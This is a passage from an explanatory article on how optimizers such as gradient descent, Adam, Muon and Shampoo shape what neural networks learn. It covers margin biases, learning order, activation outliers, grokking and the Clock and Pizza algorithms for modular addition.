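|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 5 | 3 | 2.24 | 2 |
| Sign descent | (5/3, 5/3) | 5 | 5 | 2.36 | 1.67 |

Both 3 and 5 are consistent with the training data as answers for $(0, 3)$. Among the weights that fit the data, gradient descent finds those with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm (the shortest weight vector), and sign descent finds those with the smallest $\ell_\infty$ norm (the smallest maximum absolute weight).

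The solution sign descent finds also depends on the choice of axes. Suppose we rotate the axes so that the first one points along $(2, 1)$. The training input becomes $(\sqrt{5}, 0)$. The loss now has zero slope along the second weight, so sign descent changes only the first. In the original axes, its solution is $(2, 1)$, and its prediction for the test input drops from 5 to 3. Gradient descent gives the same function with either set of axes.

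### Which margin each optimizer maximizes

In classification, suppose the unit should classify the example above as positive, meaning that its output should be above zero. The usual logistic loss keeps falling as the output grows, so the weights grow forever and only their direction converges. Gradient descent's weights grow along $(2, 1)$ and sign descent's along $(1, 1)$. For the input $(-2, 3)$, the first direction gives an output of −1 and the second gives 1, so the two units put it in different classes.

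The equivalent of "smallest weights that fit" is now a large margin. For classes labelled $y_i = \pm 1$, the margin is

$$\gamma(\theta) = \min_i \; y_i \, f\!\left(x_i; \frac{\theta}{\lVert \theta \rVert}\right)$$

which is the network's output on its least secure training example after rescaling the weights to size 1. Different measures of size favour different directions. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend earlier results on gradient descent to the optimizers that developers now use for large models:

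| Optimizer | Margin it favours | Measure of weight size |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, with or without momentum | $\ell_2$ | Length of the whole weight vector |
| Adam | $\ell_\infty$ | Largest single weight |
| Muon | Spectral | The most that any layer's weight matrix can stretch an input |

For a layer with only one output, the spectral measure equals the ordinary length, so Muon would also reach $(2, 1)$ in the one-point example. It differs from gradient descent only when a layer has several outputs.

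The theorem assumes that the network is smooth and homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by $\alpha$ multiplies its output by a fixed power of $\alpha$. It also assumes infinitesimally small steps, a learning rate that decays on a suitable schedule, and weights whose direction converges to one that classifies every training example correctly. Gronich and Vardi also remove Adam's constant $\epsilon$. They note that an earlier analysis, which kept it, found that Adam favours the $\ell_2$ margin, because the gradients eventually become so small that $\epsilon$ dominates the denominator of Adam's update and Adam behaves like gradient descent. They consider their version more realistic because $\epsilon$ is usually negligible throughout a real training run.

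Even under these assumptions, the theorem shows only that the limiting direction satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. These are local conditions that any solution with the largest possible margin would normally meet, but solutions with smaller margins can meet them too, so the theorem does not guarantee the largest margin. ReLU networks, whose units replace negative numbers with zero, are not smooth, so Gronich and Vardi need a further assumption for them, which their own experiments appear to violate.

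The predicted pattern still appeared in those experiments. Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to classify 2,048 handwritten digits as odd or even. Normalized gradient descent reached the largest $\ell_2$ margin, Muon the largest spectral margin, and Adam and a momentum version of sign descent the largest $\ell_\infty$ margins. The same ordering held for ReLU networks. The tendency the theorem describes probably extends somewhat beyond its assumptions, but they trained the networks until the loss was $10^{-8}$, far lower than a language model's loss ever gets.

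### Muon's step and the order of learning

Margins describe where training ends up. Optimizers also differ in what a network learns first, and Muon's update makes this especially clear.

A layer's weights form a matrix $W$, and so does their gradient $G$. A singular value decomposition, $G = U S V^\top$, splits the gradient into components, each of which links one direction in the layer's input to one direction in its output. The diagonal of $S$ lists the components' strengths. Gradient descent moves along each component in proportion to its strength. Muon sets all the nonzero strengths to 1:

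$$W \leftarrow W - \eta \, U V^\top$$

In practice, Muon applies this to a running average of gradients and uses a fast approximation to the decomposition. Adam also evens out its steps, but weight by weight, whereas a single component of Muon's step can involve every weight in the matrix. Rotating the axes of a layer's input or output rotates Muon's step in the same way, so Muon has no preferred axes within a layer.

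Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compare gradient descent with a simplified Muon, called Spectral GD, in networks with two linear layers. They draw on earlier mathematical results for both. A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose the correct mapping has a strong component of strength 4 and a weak one of strength 1, and the network starts with a strength of 0.0001 on each. With the two layers balanced, gradient descent changes a component's strength $a$ toward its correct value $s$ according to

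$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a)$$

Under Spectral GD, each layer's share of a component grows at a constant rate, so $a$ grows roughly as $t^2$ until it reaches $s$.

| | Strong component (target 4) | Weak component (target 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, time 2.5 | 4.00 | 0.01 |
| Gradient descent, time 10 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Spectral GD, time 1 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Spectral GD, time 2 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

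Each optimizer has its own learning rate, so we can compare the order in which they learn the components but not the times. Gradient descent finishes learning the strong component before it has made much progress on the weak one. Spectral GD learns both at the same rate and finishes the weak one first because there is less of it to learn.

Gradient descent learns the strong component before the weak one because the layers multiply each other. The gradient for a weight in one layer contains the matching weight in the other layer as a factor, so when both weights are close to zero, the gradient is too. The strong component grows out of this state first, and the loss then stays nearly flat until the weak one does the same. Spectral GD rescales even a tiny gradient to a full-sized step, so it never gets stuck on these plateaus. This is a large part of Dragutinović and colleagues' explanation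 of Muon's speed.

Gradient descent passes through simpler solutions on its way to the full one, first with one component, then two, and so on. Researchers call this a simplicity bias, though some argue that a network's architecture favours simple functions by itself. Dragutinović and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified version of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Transformers contain attention heads, which move information between positions in the input. Starting from small weights, gradient descent trains one head at a time, whereas Spectral GD trains all of them at once.

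### Whether losing the simplicity bias does harm

Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether the order of learning affects how a network handles new inputs. In one task, a linear network received the numbers 1 to 4 from seven sources, each with its own code, and had to produce the same four answers through any of seven output channels. It was trained on only 14 of the 49 source-channel pairings. SGD and Spectral GD both fitted these perfectly, but only the SGD-trained network gave correct answers on the unseen pairings. Its hidden layer had about four significant components, which is all the task needs, while the Spectral GD solution had many more.

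Another task used a small transformer and the full version of Muon. The network learned to continue sequences that go around a cycle of eight numbers in fixed steps, such as 1, 3, 5, 7. Training included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The SGD-trained network handled the unseen step of −2 nearly as well as the trained step of 2, but the Muon-trained network did poorly on it. So the SGD-trained network had learned something closer to a general procedure for moving around the cycle, while the Muon-trained network had learned something closer to a separate procedure for each step size.

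A third experiment gave a more mixed result. Dragutinović and colleagues added a bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, whose position revealed the correct label. They tested the networks on images where the pixel was missing or pointed to the wrong digit. With a pixel of ordinary brightness, the SGD-trained network relied mostly on the digit's shape, while the Muon-trained one relied more on the pixel. As the pixel became more intense, the Muon-trained network came to outperform the SGD-trained one. Whether the simplicity bias helps or hurts depends on whether the strongest pattern in the data generalizes or is a shortcut.

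Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report results more favourable to Muon in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*. They trained two image classifiers and two GPT-2-style language models, with 124 million and 354 million parameters, and tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer. On corrupted images and on text with typing errors, the Muon-trained models had the best average performance in all four cases, although SGD did slightly better on blurred and digitally degraded images with one of the two classifiers. When the models were then adapted to new tasks, the Muon-trained ones matched or beat the others throughout. All the language models were fine-tuned with Adam, so the difference between them came from the earlier training.

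They explain the better transfer by the diversity of the models' activations, which they measure by effective rank. This is roughly the number of directions over which the activations spread:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of a table of activations. Averaged over layers, the smaller language model's effective rank was 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam. For an image transformer, it was 6.9 with Muon, 3.4 with SGD and 1.9 with Adam.

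Both papers find that Muon spreads what a network learns over more directions, but Dragutinović and colleagues treat this as a sign of memorization, while Ruan and colleagues treat it as a sign of rich features. Both could be right about their own tasks. The task with seven sources has only four underlying dimensions, so any further directions a network learns are useless or harmful. Photographs and ordinary text contain many more useful patterns, and a network that neglects the weaker ones misses information it could use.

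The papers also use different baselines. Dragutinović and colleagues mainly compare Muon with SGD. On language models, Ruan and colleagues compare it only with Adam, because SGD does not train such models effectively in their setting. A developer choosing an optimizer for a language model will care more about the comparison with Adam. But the experiments on shared structure raise a problem that tests with typing errors or standard transfer tasks would probably not reveal. Neither study tested for it in a large language model.

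A smaller study suggests that the benefit depends on the model and the dataset. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (Stupariu and Manolache, 2026) compared Muon and Adam on networks for geometric data, most of which have symmetries such as rotation built in. For recognizing 3D objects, Muon raised the accuracy of three architectures by 5.2, 2.7 and 2.0 percentage points. It had a lower average error on nine of twelve molecular properties, although many of the gaps were small compared with the variation between runs. On two other molecular datasets, Muon performed about as well as Adam on one and worse on the other. Muon also produced higher effective ranks on the 3D task, but the study did not show that this caused the better accuracy. Stupariu and Manolache describe their results as preliminary.

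### The same error from different functions

These comparisons mostly measure which optimizer performs better. In the one-point example, neither optimizer performed better, since both units fitted the training data and the right answer elsewhere was unknown. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) found a realistic version of this situation in financial forecasting. They trained networks to predict the next day's volatility (the size of price movements) for stocks in the S&P 500 index. They trained each combination of four architectures and three optimizers (SGD, Adam and Muon) 13 times, and tested the networks on 564,795 held-out observations.

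Of the 66 possible comparisons between combinations, 59 showed no statistically significant difference in average error. This does not prove that the errors were equal, so Cortesi and colleagues also tested for equivalence. The errors were about 0.58, and 31 of the comparisons passed when the test allowed a difference of up to 0.005. When it allowed up to 0.01, 45 passed.

They then trained networks from identical starting weights on identical batches of data, changing only the optimizer configuration. In 11 of 12 comparisons within an architecture, predictions from networks trained with different configurations differed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as predictions from repeated runs of a single optimizer. The exception was the comparison of Adam and Muon on a transformer. Across the comparisons, the predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the errors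 differed by less than 0.7% of it.

Among recurrent networks, which read their input one day at a time, those trained with Adam also depended more on recent days, while those trained with Muon gave more weight to a band of days further back. When Cortesi and colleagues used the forecasts to build investment portfolios, the amount of trading varied by up to 58%, although risk-adjusted returns before costs were similar.

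This kind of result is easier to get when forecasting volatility. The data are noisy, and a simple linear model had the lowest error of all, so the data place few constraints on what a network learns. Cortesi and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) separately for each optimizer, so some of the difference between the functions may come from those settings rather than the update formulas.

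Because optimizers change which solutions networks learn, Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers should treat the optimizer as a source of inductive bias, like the architecture, and design optimizers to produce solutions with chosen properties instead of judging them mainly on speed. They add that the optimizer changes a network's effective expressivity, meaning the set of functions that training can reach. In the one-point example, the architecture allows the weights $(5/3, 5/3)$, but gradient descent starting from zero cannot reach them.

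In one demonstration, Pascanu and colleagues used Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradient of another. They trained small networks on three versions of a digit-recognition task, one after another. Networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions than those trained with SGD or AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and their activations had a lower effective rank even when the starting weights were identical. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that Shampoo avoids wasteful changes to the weights that spread a representation over more directions than it needs.

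This is the opposite of what the other studies found for Muon, although the two optimizers are closely related. Gronich and Vardi mention that Shampoo without its memory of past gradients takes the same kind of step as Spectral GD. Either that memory matters a great deal or the effect on rank depends on the task. The claim that changing the optimizer can change the solution is well supported. Pascanu and colleagues' proposal to design optimizers for particular properties is much less developed, and they describe their examples as closer to thought experiments.

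### Adam's preferred axes inside language models

The one-point example showed that sign descent depends on the choice of axes. In a language model, each axis of a layer's activations corresponds to one unit, so an optimizer that depends on the axes could affect what individual units do.

Many transformers have outlier activations: a few units, the same ones whatever the input, take values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, suspected that Adam causes them because it keeps separate running averages for each weight. To test this, they built OrthoAdam, which multiplies the gradient by a fixed random rotation $Q$, computes Adam's step in the rotated axes, and multiplies the result by $Q^\top$ to rotate it back. The model and its objective stay the same, and only the axes in which Adam adjusts its step sizes change.

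Kaul and colleagues measured outliers by kurtosis:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(X - \mu)^4]}{\big(\mathbb{E}[(X - \mu)^2]\big)^2}$$

where $X$ is a unit's activation, $\mu$ is the mean and the averages run over the units in a layer. It is about 3 for a normal distribution and rises steeply if a few units are extreme. The table shows their results for GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

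| Optimizer | Attention | Scale in normalization layers | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Standard | One per unit (LayerNorm) | 263.7 | 26.9 |
| Adam | Modified | One per unit (RMSNorm) | 230.4 | 26.6 |
| Adam | Modified | Single | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| SGD with momentum | Modified | Single | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | Modified | Single | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | Modified | Single | 3.0 | 26.8 |
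| OrthoAdam | Standard | Single | 323.0 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam | Modified | One per unit (RMSNorm) | 380.9 | 26.7 |

The modified attention lets a head give little weight to every token, whereas standard attention weights must add up to 1. The normalization layers rescale activations with either a single learned factor or a separate one for each unit. The SGD models trained for eight times as long as the others.

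With modified attention and a single RMSNorm scale, rotating Adam's axes (OrthoAdam) reduced kurtosis from 140 to 3 and barely affected perplexity. This is strong evidence that Adam's preferred axes contribute to the outliers. However, the outliers returned under OrthoAdam when Kaul and colleagues restored either standard attention or separate RMSNorm scales. With separate scales, kurtosis was even higher than with ordinary Adam. They describe optimizers like Adam as the "primary contributor", which is therefore too strong for ordinary transformers. Separate scales treat each unit individually, so they can also make particular axes special.

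In *S2D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) found that activation outliers became more severe from CLIP to SigLIP to SigLIP2, three image-and-text models, each trained more extensively than the last. They traced the largest activations to the strongest components of the weight matrices. They attribute the outliers to prolonged training with AdamW, but did not test this by training the same model with another optimizer.

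Outliers are an extreme case, and Kaul and colleagues suspect that they do not represent anything meaningful in the input. Ordinary units could still have meaningful axes. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied this possibility in the residual stream of 12 language models, the running total of activations that each layer reads from and adds to. For each unit in one model, they found the most strongly correlated unit in another, and measured the correlation on new sentences. They then rotated one model's axes at random and repeated the matching. A rotation preserves the distances between activation patterns, so it should make no difference if the original axes are arbitrary.

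Randomly rotating the axes lowered the average correlation only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, but the original axes did better in all 12 pairs of models. The original axes also matched recordings of human brain activity better than randomly rotated ones in every model, and they better matched linguistic features, such as correct syntax or the pleasantness of a word, in most models. But when de Varda and colleagues searched for the best possible rotation, it matched most of these targets far better than the original axes did. They therefore call the original axes "partially canonical".

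Most of this alignment develops during training. In Pythia models of five sizes, the average advantage of the original axes rose from 0.003 with random starting weights, which was not statistically significant, to 0.014 at the end of training. de Varda and colleagues name Adam as a possible source but did not compare optimizers. Alternatively, the residual stream may inherit its axes from units inside the layers. Each of those units passes through a nonlinear function separately, which makes their axes special under any optimizer.

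For interpretability researchers, reading individual units in the residual stream is therefore reasonable but incomplete. A unit tends to carry somewhat more recognizable information than a random direction does, which methods that ignore the choice of axes miss. But most of the information that de Varda and colleagues looked for lies along directions that combine many units. A large activation is also a poor guide to a unit's importance, since it may partly reflect how Adam scales its steps. If Adam does help align features with units, findings about single units in a model trained with Adam may not carry over to one trained with SGD or Muon, even if the two models represent the same information.

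## One learning rule, several algorithms: networks that learn modular addition

Changing the optimizer can lead the same architecture to a different solution, but networks can also learn different algorithms when the optimizer stays the same. The best-understood case is modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers usually replace the 12 with a prime number such as 59 or 113. The network receives two numbers as arbitrary symbols, with no indication that 5 comes after 4. It scores every possible answer and outputs the one with the highest score.

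### The Clock: adding angles by multiplication

Each hour on a clock face takes up 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Adding the angles gives 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this procedure the Clock algorithm.

A network can represent each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Two identities then give the coordinates of the sum:

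$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

$$\sin(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \sin\theta_a \cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

For 9, the cosine and sine are 0 and −1. For 5, they are −0.87 and 0.5. The identities give 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°. The score for each candidate answer $c$ is $\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$. The score is 1 for 2 o'clock, 0.87 for 1 and 3 o'clock, and −1 for 8 o'clock.

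Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this procedure in a small transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. With 113 numbers on one circle, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, a difference too small to be reliable. The network avoided this problem by using five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On a circle with frequency $k$, each number lies $k$ places further round than the one before it. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

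Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies increased the loss substantially, while deleting everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%.

### The Pizza: averaging and doubling

The Clock has to multiply a number that depends on one input by a number that depends on the other. Attention can do this, because a head multiplies information from one position by a weight that can depend on another. ReLU layers can't directly multiply two inputs. When Zhong and colleagues made attention constant, they found a procedure that works without this multiplication and called it the Pizza algorithm.

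The Pizza averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between 9 and 5 lies inside the circle at 210°. Doubling this angle gives 420°, or 60°, which again reads as 2. Doubling also works when the midpoint lies opposite the average of the two angles. The angles of 11 and 1 are 330° and 30°, which average 180°, but the midpoint of the two points lies at 0°. Doubling either 180° or 0° gives the direction of 12. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, and the region nearest each line looks like two opposite pizza slices.

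ReLU units can approximately double an angle because they can compute absolute values, and $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The simplest circuit that Zhong and colleagues describe gives 63° for 9 and 5, which is still closest to the angle for 2. The networks they examined combine more terms.

The midpoint moves toward the centre as the inputs move apart, and this weakens the signal. For an ideal version of each algorithm on one circle, the scores are

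$$\text{Clock: } \cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{2}\right| \cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$$

The table gives the score of the correct answer for four pairs that all add up to 2.

| Inputs | Angle between them | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 7 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 8 and 6 | 60° | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 and 5 | 120° | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 and 4 | 180° | 1 | 0 |

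The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the circle, which has no angle. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is also the centre, so the Pizza cannot distinguish the two pairs, although their sums are 14 and 12. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the signal for the pairs closest to opposite drops to about 0.03.

Other circles can make up for this, since numbers that are opposite at one frequency are usually not opposite at another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, with the errors concentrated at particular differences between the inputs. With three circles, the Pizza network reached 91.4%, while a Clock network got every answer right.

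### How attention affects which algorithm appears

To find out when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues trained many small transformers to add with 59 numbers, using 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs. They varied how much attention the networks could use by replacing each head's attention weights $M$ with

$$M' = \alpha M + (1 - \alpha) J$$

where $J$ is a table of ones. At $\alpha = 1$, attention works normally. At $\alpha = 0$, it is the same for every input, and only the ReLU units can combine the two numbers nonlinearly. In some experiments they also varied the network's width, from 32 to 512.

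They used two measures to classify the trained networks automatically. Gradient symmetricity compares how the score of an answer responds to small changes in the two inputs' representations. The Pizza starts by adding the inputs, so the responses are the same and the measure is close to 1. In the Clock, the effect of changing one input depends on the other, so the measure is lower. The other measure, distance irrelevance, is

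$$q = \frac{\text{average spread of correct scores among pairs with the same difference}}{\text{spread of correct scores among all pairs}}$$

where spread means standard deviation. A low value means that the difference between the inputs largely determines the score, as in the Pizza. In two typical networks, the one with constant attention had a symmetricity of 0.99 and a distance irrelevance of 0.17. The one with normal attention had 0.33 and 0.85.

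Networks mostly learned the Pizza when they had little attention and the Clock when they had more, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two. Wider networks needed more attention to learn the Clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because each attention weight is a single number. After several tries, they found a Pizza in a network of width 1,024 even with normal attention. Some networks seemed to use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. In one network with normal attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then gradually faded.

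All these transformers were trained using AdamW with the same learning rate and weight decay, so the learning rule alone does not determine the algorithm. Zhong and colleagues did not vary the rule, so it may still influence which algorithm a network learns. Their two categories cover only a minority of the networks they trained, because both algorithms require clearly circular representations. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task had these, as did 12% or less of the deeper networks. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms these networks use for future work.

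### Grokking and weight decay

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied memorized its training examples before it learned the Clock. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using all the training pairs at every step. It soon answered the training pairs correctly but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 steps, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

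Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for signs of it earlier in training. They calculated a "restricted loss" using only the five key frequencies in the network's output, which falls as the Clock circuit starts to work. They also removed those frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs. This "excluded loss" rises as the network relies less on memorization.

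| Phase | Steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fall, and the key frequencies play no part |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Restricted loss starts to fall and excluded loss rises, but performance on unseen pairs stays poor |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Loss on unseen pairs drops suddenly and the weights shrink sharply |

The sudden improvement therefore comes after the network has formed the Clock circuit, while it is losing the memorized solution. Nanda and colleagues attribute this loss to weight decay. With their settings, AdamW shrinks every weight by 0.1% at each step, so a weight that the gradient does not rebuild loses about 63% of its size in 1,000 steps. Both solutions fit the training pairs, but the Clock uses smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form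 of regularization (a restriction that discourages complicated solutions).

*Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) repeated this set-up with five related optimizers. With weight decay, all 15 runs grokked, after 11,400 to 21,900 steps. Without it, runs with ordinary Adam had not grokked after 50,000 steps and got only about a quarter of the unseen pairs right.

Weight decay is part of the learning rule, so the rule does affect whether these networks memorize or learn to add, but it is not the only influence. The delay disappeared when Nanda and colleagues provided enough training data. Barez and colleagues describe research in which changing the size of the starting weights could produce or eliminate grokking.

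The two progress measures depend on frequencies found in the finished network, so researchers can use the measures to explain the jump afterwards but not to predict it. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to forecast when such a transition will happen.

### Starting weights and the choice of frequencies

Addition modulo 113 does not itself favour the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) explains how random starting weights can determine which frequencies are learned by a simpler network, with one hidden layer and no attention. The main example is a network with 512 hidden units that adds modulo 23.

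At first, each unit's weights are a random mixture of all 11 possible frequencies. During training, each frequency grows separately. It grows faster if it is already large and if its wave in the unit's input weights is well aligned with its wave in the output weights. Because growth speeds up as a frequency gets larger, a small advantage at the start is enough for one frequency to dominate the unit. He et al. prove this for small starting weights and units that square their input. Every unit follows the same learning rule, and its starting weights determine which frequency it learns.

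The units' combined output has a flaw related to the Pizza's. In an idealized network with squaring units, the correct answer scores $p/2 - 1$, where $p$ is the modulus, and most wrong answers score −1, up to a constant scale. But twice either input scores $p/4 - 1$. For 4 + 9 modulo 23, the correct answer, 13, scores 10.5, while 8 and 18 each score 4.75. The correct answer still scores highest, and increasing the weights of a large enough network can make the gap as wide as necessary.

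He and colleagues also give a slightly different account of grokking. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the weights shrank throughout circuit formation and cleanup. In He and colleagues' experiment, which used a larger share of the pairs for training and stronger weight decay, the weights were still growing when the loss on unseen pairs began to fall. They conclude that at this stage, reducing the error strengthens each unit's leading frequency while weight decay removes the others, and that weight decay dominates only later.

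Other recent work compares AdamW with Muon on this task. In *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026), both optimizers fitted the training pairs quickly, but Muon reached lasting generalization after a median of 5,400 steps, compared with 8,300 for AdamW. However, none of the Muon settings was fully stable, and accuracy could later collapse. *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (2026) found the opposite at a high learning rate, where Muon was more stable than AdamW. After first reaching 95% accuracy, AdamW runs dropped below 90% 58 to 82 times, while Muon runs did so 11 to 15 times. The more stable optimizer therefore seems to depend on the settings. Differences in speed and stability don't show whether the two optimizers lead to different algorithms, because a network could reach the same algorithm quickly or slowly.

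### One abstract algorithm behind both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They call it the approximate Chinese remainder theorem, after a theorem that breaks a modular sum into smaller ones. On a clock face, for example, the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4 are enough to identify an hour. To find 9 + 5, we can start by dividing both numbers by 3, which leaves remainders of 0 and 2. Their sum therefore leaves 2, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. Dividing each number by 4 leaves 1, so the sum again leaves 2, and the answer must be 2, 6 or 10. The answer is 2, the only hour on both lists.

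A prime number such as 59 can't be broken down like this. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate lists instead. Each hidden unit is active for a group of numbers that lie close together on the circle for its frequency. Each frequency orders the numbers differently, so several overlapping groups can single out one answer. They compare this to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a graph, which is the same whether a program stores its data in a queue or a linked list.

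They trained networks with one to four layers, including the constant-attention and normal-attention transformers that Zhong and colleagues had studied. In the first layer, they could usually replace each unit's input with a simple sine wave without reducing accuracy, though later transformer layers needed more complicated waves. Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their experiments supported this. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, networks tended to use frequencies that correspond to exact lists.

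Architecture still affected how many frequencies the networks learned. Networks with one hidden layer and fixed input representations learned every possible frequency, as He and colleagues' network did. Adding a layer, or letting training adjust the input representations, reduced the number to a few, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

This evidence is stronger for the sine waves than for the claim of a single algorithm. McCracken and colleagues prove that any ReLU unit whose input follows such a wave is active on one of these approximate lists. Their description must therefore fit any network with these waves, whether it multiplies its inputs or averages them. It may also cover some of the networks that Zhong and colleagues set aside as non-circular, because plotting waves of different frequencies against one another can produce complicated curves.

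Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that networks with constant and normal attention have equivalent representations as well as the same algorithm. They reached this conclusion by studying all the units that share a frequency as a group, across hundreds of circuits. If they are right, we still need to explain why Zhong and colleagues found that the distance between the inputs strongly affected the scores in one kind of network and not in the other.

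### When two networks share an algorithm

This disagreement is partly about what "the same algorithm" means. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two descriptions are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They argue that this only makes sense relative to a chosen level of abstraction.

Sun and Toneva tested a measure of equivalence on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. Their score is high when the procedure each network implements cannot be identified from the networks' representations alone. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. Two networks can therefore be more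 or less alike in how they solve a problem, and a yes-or-no answer about whether they use the same algorithm can hide these differences in degree.

For modular addition, the answer depends on what has to match:

| What has to match | A Clock and a Pizza | Two Clocks with different frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to every sum | Same | Same |
| The use of overlapping approximate lists | Same | Same |
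| The way the network combines its inputs | Different | Same |
| The frequencies | Same or different | Different |

The most useful level depends on what someone wants to predict. Knowing that a network uses overlapping lists is enough to estimate how many frequencies it will need for a larger modulus. Predicting which sums it will get wrong after losing some of its circles requires knowing whether it multiplies or averages. How many algorithms a learning rule produces also depends on the level. Zhong and colleagues trained networks with AdamW and got at least two algorithms if the way of combining inputs matters, but the Clock and the Pizza count as one if only the overlapping lists do.

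## How much of the result is due to the rule rather than architecture, data or search path

Zhong and colleagues got either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm from the same learning rule by changing how much attention a network could use. Some researchers go further and argue that the learning rule hardly matters, because most of the weight settings that fit the training data also give sensible answers to new inputs. If so, networks trained by almost any method that fits the data will generalize, not just those trained by gradient descent.

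### Counting the settings that fit

A network with few enough weight settings to count by hand shows why this might be true. Each hidden ReLU unit has an input weight $u$ and an output weight $v$, and the network adds up the units' contributions. Every weight is −1, 0 or 1. The correct function leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, but the only training example is an input of 1 with a target of 1.

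With two hidden units, there are 81 possible settings, and 14 of them fit the example. Ten of those 14 also give the correct answer of 0 for an input of −1. One unit is enough to compute the correct function, so the other can take any of the five settings that contribute nothing. Only two settings produce a function that needs both units, such as the absolute value. Functions that need less of the network therefore have more settings that produce them.

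| Hidden units | Settings that fit the example | Correct at −1, among settings that fit | Correct at −1, among all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 9 | 100% | 78% |
| 2 | 14 of 81 | 71% | 63% |
| 3 | 150 of 729 | 56% | 53% |
| 4 | 1,456 of 6,561 | 47% | 46% |

The benefit shrinks as the network gets wider, because more units can change the output at −1 without affecting the output at 1. With four units, fitting the example barely constrains the output at −1.

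Gradient descent avoids this problem here. For an input of 1, a unit with a negative $u$ outputs zero and has a gradient of zero, so training doesn't change it. If the weights can take any value and start very small, the output for an input of −1 stays close to 0 no matter how many units there are.

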